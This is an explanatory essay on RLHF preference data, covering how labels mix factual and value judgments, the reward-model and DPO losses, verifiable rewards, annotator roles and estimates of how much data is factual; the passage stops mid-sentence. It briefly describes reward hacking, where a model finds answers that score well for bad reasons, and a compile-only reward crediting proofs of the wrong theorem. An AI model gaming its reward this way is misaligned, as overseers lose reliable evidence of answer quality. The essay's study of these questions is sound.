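# Factual judgments and value judgments in the preference data that trains language models

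## How preference labels are collected and turned into training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers to predict which ones people would prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it for Claude.

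Annotators are people who judge model answers, either for pay or by invitation. When an annotator chooses one of two answers, the record of that choice is called a preference label. The label has the same form whether the choice rests on facts that someone could look up or on taste or values, which looking things up can't settle.

Developers rely on labels because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most requests, and because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives the ease of judging as a core intuition for why RLHF works.

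### A choice between two answers

Suppose a user with a headache asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. Answer A is one blunt sentence giving the limit as 4 grams in 24 hours. Answer B is three friendly paragraphs with sympathy for the headache, advice to rest and drink water, and a limit of 6 grams. An annotator with a long queue of comparisons picks B, even though 4 grams is the standard limit for a healthy adult and 6 grams is dangerous.

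That click combines two judgments. One concerns the dose, and it is a checkable judgment: a test, a source, an expert procedure or a later outcome could show it to be right or wrong. The event or procedure that settles a checkable judgment is its resolution. Here the resolution is dull, since someone only has to open the leaflet in the packet. The other judgment is that a warm answer beats a curt one. This is a value judgment, a judgment of taste, priority or moral weight that would remain open after everyone knew all the relevant facts. A nurse and a patient who agree on everything there is to know about paracetamol can still disagree about how much sympathy belongs in a reply. (Plenty of judgments are harder to sort than these two, and sorting them takes some care.)

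Real data look much the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The label would be the same whether they chose it because they knew who the president was or because they liked full sentences or caution.

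Annotators often supply more than a choice between two responses. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude that doesn't allow ties. Some interfaces also invite notes, or a rating for the whole conversation. According to Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the book, almost everyone trains on pairs "binarized to chosen/rejected" and stores any ratings separately. The training data therefore usually leaves out the notes and the strength of the preference, and the scales don't record the annotator's reasons.

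The choice is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often better than the alternative shown but still not correct. If both answers had overstated the paracetamol limit, the annotator would still have picked one, and it would have entered the dataset as the chosen answer.

Developers buy labels from data vendors and agree with them on long written instructions, which outsiders seldom see. OpenAI's guidance for InstructGPT, on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless, is one of the few public examples. According to Lambert, a small contract costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data thrown away. Companies also show their own users two answers side by side and record which one they choose. Anthropic still collects preferences from crowd workers, and its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection"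 first among their tasks. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore learn most of what they can about the contents of preference data from a handful of public datasets, and the labs' private ones may differ.

### What training does with the label

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the numbers that the reward model gives to the two answers. The model assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring A depends only on the difference between them:

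P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Liu and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because only differences matter. A score therefore measures how an answer would fare against others, and no value of r marks the point at which an answer becomes true.

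To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For each label they compute a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so the expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice. Suppose the reward model scores A, the accurate answer, one point above B, but the annotator chose B. The model gives that choice a probability of 27%, so the loss is 1.31. If the annotator had chosen A, the loss would have been 0.31. Training on this label raises B's score and lowers A's.

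The size of that correction depends only on the two scores. It is the same whether the annotator believed the 6-gram figure or never looked at it and simply enjoyed the tone. The correction also doesn't target any particular part of the text. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer, and fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Training can therefore reward anything that distinguishes B from A, including its length, its warmth and its wrong dose.

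The next stage trains the language model itself. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) the probability under the starting model, which has usually already trained on demonstrations of good answers. RLHF looks for the model that maximises

average of r(y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average runs over prompts and the answers that the model writes to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and is zero when the two agree. The number τ sets how heavily drift is penalized. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a language model trained against it without restraint tends to find answers that score well for bad reasons, which is called reward hacking. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that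 this tendency increases as models become larger and more capable. The penalty limits the size of the drift but does not depend on whether the drift is towards friendlier prose or higher doses.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. It exploits the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r(y)/τ), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the same equation gives an answer's score in terms of probabilities: r(y) equals τ · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that developers can apply to the language model directly:

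loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

Each logarithm measures how much more likely the new model is to give an answer than the starting model was, and β is the same parameter as τ. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

In both losses, the annotator contributes one bit: which answer is "chosen" and which is "rejected". The RLHF objective contains no labels, only the scores learned from those bits. None of these formulas includes the reason for a choice. Some researchers multiply the difference in scores by a number for each annotator's reliability. But this number measures how closely a person's choices follow the common scores, so someone with unusual taste and someone who guesses at doses can both be rated unreliable.

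RLHF borrowed its methods for optimising a single score from control theory, where an engineer can state exactly what success is, such as using the least energy for a manoeuvre. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues that the field then applied these methods to human preferences, which drift over time and have no exact definition of success. That is a fair description of preferences about tone. It fits the paracetamol limit less well, because the standard of success there is about as definite as any in engineering, and RLHF still reduces it to somebody's preference.

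### Verifiable rewards, and what they leave to preferences

When developers can check an answer during training, they can do without human preference labels. They can instead use a verifiable reward, which comes from checking the answer, for example by running tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this kind of training keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a check that gives a positive reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise.

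The approach became prominent in 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained by running its programs against test cases and checking its mathematical answers with verifiers. The approach is now routine. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used 2,847 problems from past olympiad-level programming contests; the training system compiles each solution, runs it against the tests, and awards 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Training also uses code to check whether responses follow instructions that can be verified by counting or matching text. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Code can check the first letters but not whether the poem is good.

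The word "verifiable" is now used fairly loosely. In the mathematics and science training for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, another language model judges whether an answer is right. For one set of tool-use tasks in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the reward is the share of required criteria that the model meets, minus deductions for prohibited actions. Someone had to choose those criteria and decide how much to deduct for each violation. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues more generally that being able to check an answer does not by itself determine what to reward, or by how much.

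Preference labels are still used for tasks that can't be checked automatically, which are mostly conversation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this stage of training, advises developers to make a task verifiable whenever they can, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness is usually hard to verify. DeepSeek ran into this limit early, when a version of R1 trained purely on rule-based rewards mixed languages in its answers. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), DeepSeek responded by using example answers and preferences in the final stages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) follows a similar order. Its training relies mainly on verifiable rewards, which come first, and ends with RLHF to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people.

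For its successor, NVIDIA trained a specialist "alignment teacher" for chat, primarily by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data, and then transferred its behaviour to the final model. The teacher supplied the training signal for 20% of the prompts in the first stage of the transfer and 30% in the second. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists the sources of its preference labels: HelpSteer3 (NVIDIA's own public dataset), part of a set of 140,000 human preferences from Arena (a site where visitors compare two models' answers), and a synthetic safety set.

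DeepSeek has since moved further from the classic pipeline. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping the reward model that outputs only a score. Instead, the language model grades answers itself, using written rubrics and "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". This greatly reduces the number of labels but still involves value judgments, since writing a rubric for a good conversation requires deciding what makes one good.

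Annotators still judge some factual questions that could be checked, because nobody has arranged the check. Lambert's lecture comes close to describing a clean division, with facts going to checkers and taste going to annotators: "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer." But the paracetamol question has a right answer, and it goes to an annotator anyway because it arrives as ordinary chat, with no test suite or reference answer attached. Developers have begun to check some questions of this sort. *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, for example, describes training a model to abstain when it is uncertain rather than invent an answer.

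Preference data mixes factual questions that an annotator settled with a click and matters of taste, and both are recorded the same way, as one bit. The share of each therefore matters, as does the effect of mixing them on reward models and the language models trained on them. If the two kinds of judgment need different treatment, developers have to work out which incentives suit each. Where a question has a resolution, they could score annotators against the outcome. Where it has none, they could pay annotators according to how their reports relate to other people's, or have them discuss the question before they choose.

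## Telling a checkable judgment from a value judgment

The paracetamol comparison is easy to sort because an annotator can check half of it against a leaflet. Many comparisons have no such reference, and an annotator's confidence doesn't show which kind of judgment they are making, since people can be as sure about a joke as about a dose. Three tests help, and they are easiest to understand through particular questions an annotator might face: whether an answer gives the right paracetamol limit, whether a proof is valid, which of two forecasts of next month's interest rate decision is better, whether a joke about old people is offensive, and which of two poems about a goldfish is better.

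### Three tests

The most practical test is whether anyone can name a procedure or an outcome that would settle the question. Reading the leaflet settles the question about the dose, and an expert or a computer can settle the one about the proof by checking every step. We can't check the forecast until next month, when the central bank will either cut rates or not. But one decision is weak evidence about whether a 70% forecast was good, and it takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

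Nothing similar exists for the poems. A prize jury could pick a winner, but its verdict wouldn't show that a reader who preferred the other poem had made a mistake. A vote on whether to ban the joke wouldn't show that the losing side was mistaken either. The test has to exclude procedures that merely end a dispute, because a majority vote can end any dispute.

Another test is whether people would still disagree if they all knew the same facts. Two annotators who disagree about the dose will stop once they have both read the leaflet, and two mathematicians will usually stop once one of them points to the faulty step. For forecasts, the facts have to include ones that nobody knows yet. Two economists can study the same figures today and still put the chance of a rate cut at 30% and 70%, and they may disagree until the bank announces its decision. People can still disagree about the poems however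 much they know about metre or goldfish.

Missing information can look like a difference in values. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous inputs, where people lack information they need, from "polyphonic" ones, which are open to several valid perspectives. Whether a post containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech can depend on who wrote it, so a reader who doesn't know the author lacks a relevant fact. "I hate boomers" is clear, but people still differ over whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. Some annotators would change their minds about a joke if they learned who told it and to whom, and any disagreement that remained would be about values.

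Disagreement in a dataset is a poor substitute for this thought experiment. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces it to the data, the task and the annotators, and classes some of it as random. The paper cites Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels may express no real preference. Agreement is no more reliable as a sign of a factual judgment, since every annotator in a pool might happen to like warm answers.

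The remaining test is whether the standard for judging an answer is independent of people's opinions or consists of them. Six grams of paracetamol a day would be dangerous even if every annotator believed otherwise, and an invalid proof would be invalid even if many people admired it. Whether a central bank cuts rates depends on what a few central bankers think, but not on what the annotator thinks, so the annotator still has an independent standard to judge by.

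*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) classes offensiveness among standards that consist of a community's beliefs or values, so part of the question about the joke is checkable. A good survey could show whether most pensioners find the joke offensive, and an annotator who had predicted the opposite would be wrong. The survey couldn't settle whose reaction should count, or whether a language model should avoid every joke that offends pensioners. The poems have no independent standard and no agreed community of readers to survey.

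The wording of a question matters as much as its subject. "Is this joke offensive?" could be about how the annotator reacts, how other people react, or what a model ought to do. A survey could answer only the question about other people. How often each kind of question appears in preference data has to be measured.

### What developers want the judgment for

Coyne also considers what role annotators are supposed to play, and describes three.

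In the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. An annotator should answer as the designers would, and designers who disagree with a label are free to overrule it. InstructGPT fits this model. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they chose annotators partly by how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own.

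On the evidence model, annotators give designers information that the designers lack and would be irrational to ignore. The information may concern a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or a community's beliefs and preferences, such as what it finds offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work under this model because its researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter the workers by agreement.

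On the authority model, annotators' choices give designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, whether or not their answers are correct. A single crowd worker lacks this authority. A group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to be bound by its choices, which would make it a kind of "mini-legislature". Coyne's examples include jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues in which a classifier's developers choose which groups' judgments should determine its output, and in what proportions.

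Each role calls for different choices when developers collect labels:

| What annotators provide | Whom to select | What to ask | How to validate labels | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own answers, or between annotators | A single verdict is usually enough |
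| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Compare between annotators | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Don't expect agreement with designers or between annotators | Keep the share of people giving each answer |
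| Authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Don't expect agreement with designers or between annotators | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

The case for combining annotators' factual judgments into a single verdict rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If three annotators each have a 70% chance of getting a dose right, and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven annotators, this rises to 92%. But if each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because a friendly tone sways them, a majority of three is right just 35% of the time. This reasoning doesn't apply to a community's preferences. If 60 out of 100 people find a joke offensive, the finding is that 60% share, which the single label "offensive" doesn't record.

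Developers can't always combine these roles. Coyne calls mixing extension and authority inconsistent, because developers who select annotators for agreement with the company can't also treat them as independent representatives of the public. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because annotators would have to follow two standards at once. They don't conflict when the designers only want to get the facts right or to follow the community's view. The designers should then choose annotators who can do that, whether or not they share the designers' other opinions. Evidence and authority are the easiest to combine. Coyne illustrates this with the philosopher David Estlund's comparison to juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries track the truth and because jurors are randomly selected.

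Coyne describes three ways inconsistent designs fail. In self-defeat, parts of the process work against each other, as when a developer wants to learn community standards but removes annotators who disagree with its staff. Fragmentation comes from vague instructions. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them to guess whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. The resulting labels mix all three, and Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often agree so little. In misattribution, a developer misdescribes the process to the public. A company might advertise that experts or the public made the decisions while keeping much of the control, and so appear to hand over responsibility that it still has.

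Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators, instructions, validation and method of combining labels. Coyne would judge the accuracy of a medication dose by evidence about facts, and offensiveness by evidence about a community's preferences. Designers can mostly follow their own preferences on tone, since a company has a legitimate say in how its product sounds. The authority model suits the question of whether a language model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the public should have a say in whether the model refuses.

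Annotators' judgments about the paracetamol limit are second-hand evidence at best, so it is better for developers to read the leaflet when it is available. Annotators' judgments are more useful for facts that they know first-hand or that are hard to look up.

Splitting also leaves open how to weigh the dimensions. If one group of annotators finds answer B warmer and another finds answer A more accurate, someone still has to decide how much warmth, if any, makes up for a wrong dose. Coyne acknowledges that the proposal doesn't resolve this, but replies that any single reward already contains an implicit weighting. That is a good argument for splitting, because developers can examine and change a weight they have written down. Coyne adds that designers can also ask whether extension, evidence or authority should settle the weights. This is less of a solution, since someone must still choose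 among the three.

### Judgments that contain both kinds

Some questions, such as "Is this answer harmful?", are hard to classify as checkable or value judgments because answering them requires both predicting consequences and deciding how much those consequences matter.

Suppose a user asks how to open a common type of door lock without the key. Whether a full answer is harmful depends on what would happen if the model gave it to everyone who asked. Let b be the number of locked-out people it would help and n the number of extra burglaries it would make possible. Let w be the number of locked-out people whom it would have to help to make up for one burglary. The answer does more harm than good if

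n × w > b

Three annotators, Anna, Ben and Carol, all expect the answer to help 500 people. Anna expects 2 burglaries and sets w at 100, so she puts the harm at 200 and judges the answer acceptable. Ben also sets w at 100 but expects 10 burglaries, so he puts the harm at 1,000 and judges the answer harmful. Carol expects 2 burglaries but sets w at 400, so she puts the harm at 800 and also judges the answer harmful. Ben and Carol give the same label, but crime figures could settle Ben's disagreement with Anna and not Carol's, which is over w. A developer could learn this by asking for n and w separately.

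Some philosophers doubt that anyone can complete this kind of split. Their argument turns on thick concepts, which combine evaluation with non-evaluative description (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thick Ethical Concepts*). The standard example is "cruel". Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argued that the word can't be divided into a description, "causes deep suffering", and an attitude of disapproval. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused great pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a young person to stop them from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. "Suffering" doesn't just mean pain and is itself partly evaluative. To apply "cruel" well, a speaker has to be able to take up, at least in imagination, the moral point of view behind it.

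"Harmful" raises the same difficulty. The lock example largely avoids it because burglaries are easy to count and nearly everyone regards them as bad. Suppose instead that a model encourages a lonely teenager to rely on it for company. People have to decide whether such reliance is a harm before they can predict how much harm it will do, so the prediction depends on a value judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives "dangerous technology" as a similar term in scientific language, and reports John Dupré's view that neutral translations of such terms lose something because human interests are involved.

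Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that accepting even a plain factual claim involves a value judgment. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept it, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the remaining risk of error "inductive risk."

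A simple decision rule captures the point. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (F + R)

If accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one, any probability above 50% is enough to mark a claim correct. If accepting a false claim is 99 times worse, the threshold is 99%. An annotator who marks a dose correct without being certain has therefore judged both how likely the claim is to be true and how much a mistake would matter.

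One response is to leave the second judgment to somebody else. In *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists neither accept nor reject hypotheses; they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already replied that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. Heather Douglas later pointed out that values also affect earlier stages of research. In studies of rats exposed to dioxin, for example, experts often disagreed about whether tissue samples were cancerous, and whether to classify them cautiously depended partly on the consequences of underestimating the risk.

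These objections show that the separation is incomplete, but it can still be useful. An annotator who reports a 90% chance that a dose is correct may have made some small value judgments along the way. But the developer now makes the much larger choice between a threshold of 50% and one of 99%, and can set different thresholds for drugs and for trivia. Later outcomes can also show whether an annotator's probabilities were accurate, but not whether a threshold was right.

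Putnam accepted distinctions of this sort but rejected a dichotomy, the idea that every judgment must fall on one side or the other. Ordinary distinctions don't apply to every case. Developers can do without the dichotomy. They can look up the dose, ask about burglaries separately from how much weight to give them, and leave "cruel" as a single judgment without splitting it into a factual part and a value part. Putnam also warned that calling something a value judgment tends in practice to stop discussion. But people can still give each other good reasons on a question that no further fact would settle.

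### Judging facts and judging rules

If a judgment has separable factual parts, one could collect those parts and work out the verdict by rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether such verdicts match the ones people reach themselves. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and a set of guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

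The researchers recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into two conditions. In the descriptive condition, people looked at an image or a piece of text and answered whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a participant found at least one feature. In the normative condition, people read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Each setting had 2,000 items, and each item received 20 judgments per condition.

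The descriptive condition produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same results. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Verdicts differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. The share rose to 63% among contentious meals, where at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed with the majority.

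The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. The gap remained when they told people in an additional descriptive condition what the judgment was about, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. The order in which participants judged the violation and identified the features also made no difference.

The difference also appeared in models trained on the labels. Those trained on descriptive labels were worse at predicting people's verdicts on rule violations, and in every setting they were more likely to predict a violation where people had found none. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20% to 40% noise was added to the labels, or when 50% to 95% of the data was removed.

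Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. Misjudging a skirt's length is a factual mistake, but wrongly finding that it violates a rule may hurt its wearer. If so, participants acted in line with the rule about inductive risk by demanding more evidence when a false accusation would do more harm. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly. Its "facts" were also partly subjective, since people can disagree about whether a dog is large, and all the participants came from one platform. It is therefore better evidence about the difference between describing a thing and enforcing a rule than about the difference between pure facts and pure values.

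The study also doesn't establish which verdict is right, and a developer might have good reasons to prefer the stricter one. But developers who split annotation into factual features and then combine them with their own rule can't assume the result matches what people would have decided. If they want people's verdicts, they need to collect those too.

### How the boundary moves as checking improves

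What developers can check changes over time, and mathematics is the clearest example. The validity of a proof has always been a matter of fact, but other mathematicians usually had to read the proof to establish it, which could take years. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes so many steps that mathematicians generally use software such as Lean, a language for writing proofs as code that a computer can check.

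In September 2026 an Anthropic model completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), this was the last theorem on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges for the field. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the next day that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

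Most of the certification was mechanical. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. But software alone can't establish that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had examined the statement carefully.

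This step matters a good deal when AI writes the code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out the necessary tests in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before the Riemann proof appeared. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Buzzard noted that OpenAI had released Lean code with 290 theorems, and that in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did. A training reward that checked only whether the code compiled could give full reward to a proof of the wrong statement.

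A proof can also be valid without being good to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The checks establish that the hypothesis is true without explaining why. Mathematicians who agree on every line of the proof may still disagree about which explanation is more illuminating, because that is partly a matter of taste.

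An annotator comparing two proofs used to judge validity and clarity in a single choice. When a proof has a formal version, developers can now check its validity with Lean, ask experts whether the formal statement matches the question, and ask annotators only which proof is clearer. Validity never depended on opinion, but checking it this way has become practical enough to use in training. Developers therefore need to review from time to time which questions they send to annotators, because some that once had no practical check will now have one.

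## How much preference data is factual

The share of preference data that is factual depends on whether one counts prompts or labels. Many of a dataset's prompts can have a correct answer even if few of its labels carry any information about correctness.

### Three different shares

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of answers, each pair has one label. Sixty of the prompts have a correct answer, such as a date, a dose or the output of a program. The other 40 ask for poems, jokes or help wording an apology.

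For 40 of the 60 prompts with a correct answer, the two responses are equally accurate. Usually both are right, and occasionally both make the same mistake. In the other 20 pairs, one response is right and the other is wrong. The annotator notices the mistake in 8 of these and picks the right response because of it. In the remaining 12, the annotator misses the mistake, chooses based on tone or length, and picks the right response by chance in 6. In 2 pairs where both responses are right, the annotator wrongly believes that one contains an error and picks the other for that reason.

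| What one counts | Number in the invented set of 100 pairs |
|---|---|
| Prompts that have a correct answer | 60 |
| Pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong | 20 |
| Choices that annotators made on grounds of correctness | 10 |

A developer could send 60 of the prompts to an automatic checker. Twenty of the labels could teach a model to prefer right answers to wrong ones, and annotators were trying to judge accuracy in only 10 cases. A developer can't work out any of these numbers from the labels alone. Fourteen of the 20 labels favour the right answer, but the record doesn't show which 8 were informed choices and which 6 were lucky.

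No study appears to have directly counted how many labels in a real preference dataset rest on checkable judgments. Researchers have measured what prompts are about, which features of an answer predict whether annotators choose it, and why annotators disagree. These measurements give a rough idea of the first share and only hints about the other two.

### What people ask about

The share of prompts with a correct answer is the easiest to estimate, because it doesn't depend on why annotators chose as they did. An estimate can start from a dataset's list of tasks. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* contains over 40,000 samples, including science and engineering questions, coding tasks in 14 programming languages and conversations in 13 natural languages. Many of the coding and science prompts presumably have correct answers.

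But task names only roughly indicate whether a judgment is factual. A coding prompt may ask for a function that works or for an opinion on how to name variables, and the paracetamol question would count as general chat. Labels from the comparison site Arena, also called LMArena, are even harder to sort by task because visitors type whatever they like.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 entries in HH-RLHF by the human value they involve. HH-RLHF is the public dataset from Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants. They drew up seven categories from philosophy journals and labeled the entries by hand. "Information seeking", which covers practical questions that need an answer soon, accounted for 37%. "Wisdom and knowledge", which covers questions asked out of curiosity or to learn a skill, accounted for 31%. The rest involved duty (10%), civility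 (8%), empathy (6%), well-being (6%) and justice or rights (3%). The five annotators agreed well on a trial set of 200, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The researchers then trained a classifier on these annotations and ran it on three whole datasets. The two information categories together made up about 66% of HH-RLHF, 84% of OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and 93% of Alpaca GPT-4. People who checked 500 of the classifier's decisions agreed with 84% of them.

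The classifier detects the topic of a conversation, which rarely changes between the chosen and rejected answers, so its results don't show that two-thirds of the labels in HH-RLHF are factual. It put 33.8% of the chosen answers and 33.7% of the rejected ones under wisdom and knowledge, and the share under justice was the same for both. For WebGPT, Obi and colleagues classified each question with only the first of its two answers, and for Alpaca they classified single answers, so those figures don't compare answers.

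The categories are also an imperfect guide to which prompts have a correct answer. In one information-seeking example, a user asks for the closest place to get a flu vaccination, and the assistant recommends a county clinic in Binghamton, New York, to anyone in the United States. This is wrong for nearly everyone in the country, but it can be checked. A question about the fastest way to lose ten pounds was categorized as well-being, although much of any answer to it could also be checked.

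Evidence from ordinary use gives a lower figure. *Values in the Wild* (2025), by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to grade users' conversations with Claude on a four-level scale. Level 1 is for purely objective queries, such as the chemical formula for photosynthesis. Level 4 is for conversations that depend entirely on personal values, such as whether the user would be happier on a rural homestead or in their city tech job. Anthropic reports that the researchers started with 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 and kept only those at levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210, or about 44%.

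By this measure, about 56% of conversations were mostly or wholly objective. But these are conversations with users, and developers may choose quite different prompts for annotators. The grading also applies to a whole conversation, so one that is mainly about how to comfort a sick friend could still include a factual claim about a drug's dose. The other 44% don't all involve values, because, as Huang and colleagues note, discussions of software are often about technical preferences that reflect nothing deeper. Anthropic later analysed 309,815 conversations with newer models, but it selected only subjective tasks, so the sample gives no new estimate of their share.

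In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used the same grading prompt with GPT-4.1 mini to filter seven preference datasets before analysing them. They don't report how many rows the filter removed from any of them. Those counts would be the best available estimate of how many prompts in preference data have a correct answer, and publishing them would take almost no effort.

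Movva and colleagues also describe inconsistently what the filter removed. In the main text, they write that they removed queries with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, and kept doubtful cases. In an appendix, they write that they removed rows in which the model marked both responses as subjective. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, contains the same contradiction (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

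The appendix almost certainly says "subjective" where it should say "objective". In the published version, the researchers explain that they wanted subjective conversations because correctness might dominate the labels on objective queries. The patterns they found concern abortion, religion, role-play and travel tips, and a filter that removed subjective rows would have removed most of them. The corrected rule also explains their remark about doubtful cases, because it removes a row only if the model marks both responses as objective.

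### Which differences predict the choice

The data left after filtering give some idea of what annotators respond to when a prompt has no obvious right answer. Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, the ways paired answers in a dataset differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict the label. If both answers in every pair gave the same dose, the dataset would not show whether annotators cared about doses.

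Their method finds these differences without a list of guesses drawn up in advance. It has three steps.

1. A standard OpenAI model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small neural network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few ingredients. Here it learns 32 ingredients, called features, for each dataset, and uses about four of them for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if it is more present in answer A, and negative if it is more present in B.

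2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what sets the two answers apart, for example "uses emojis". Another model then applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate with its numerical values.

3. The researchers test whether each feature predicts the label, using the formula

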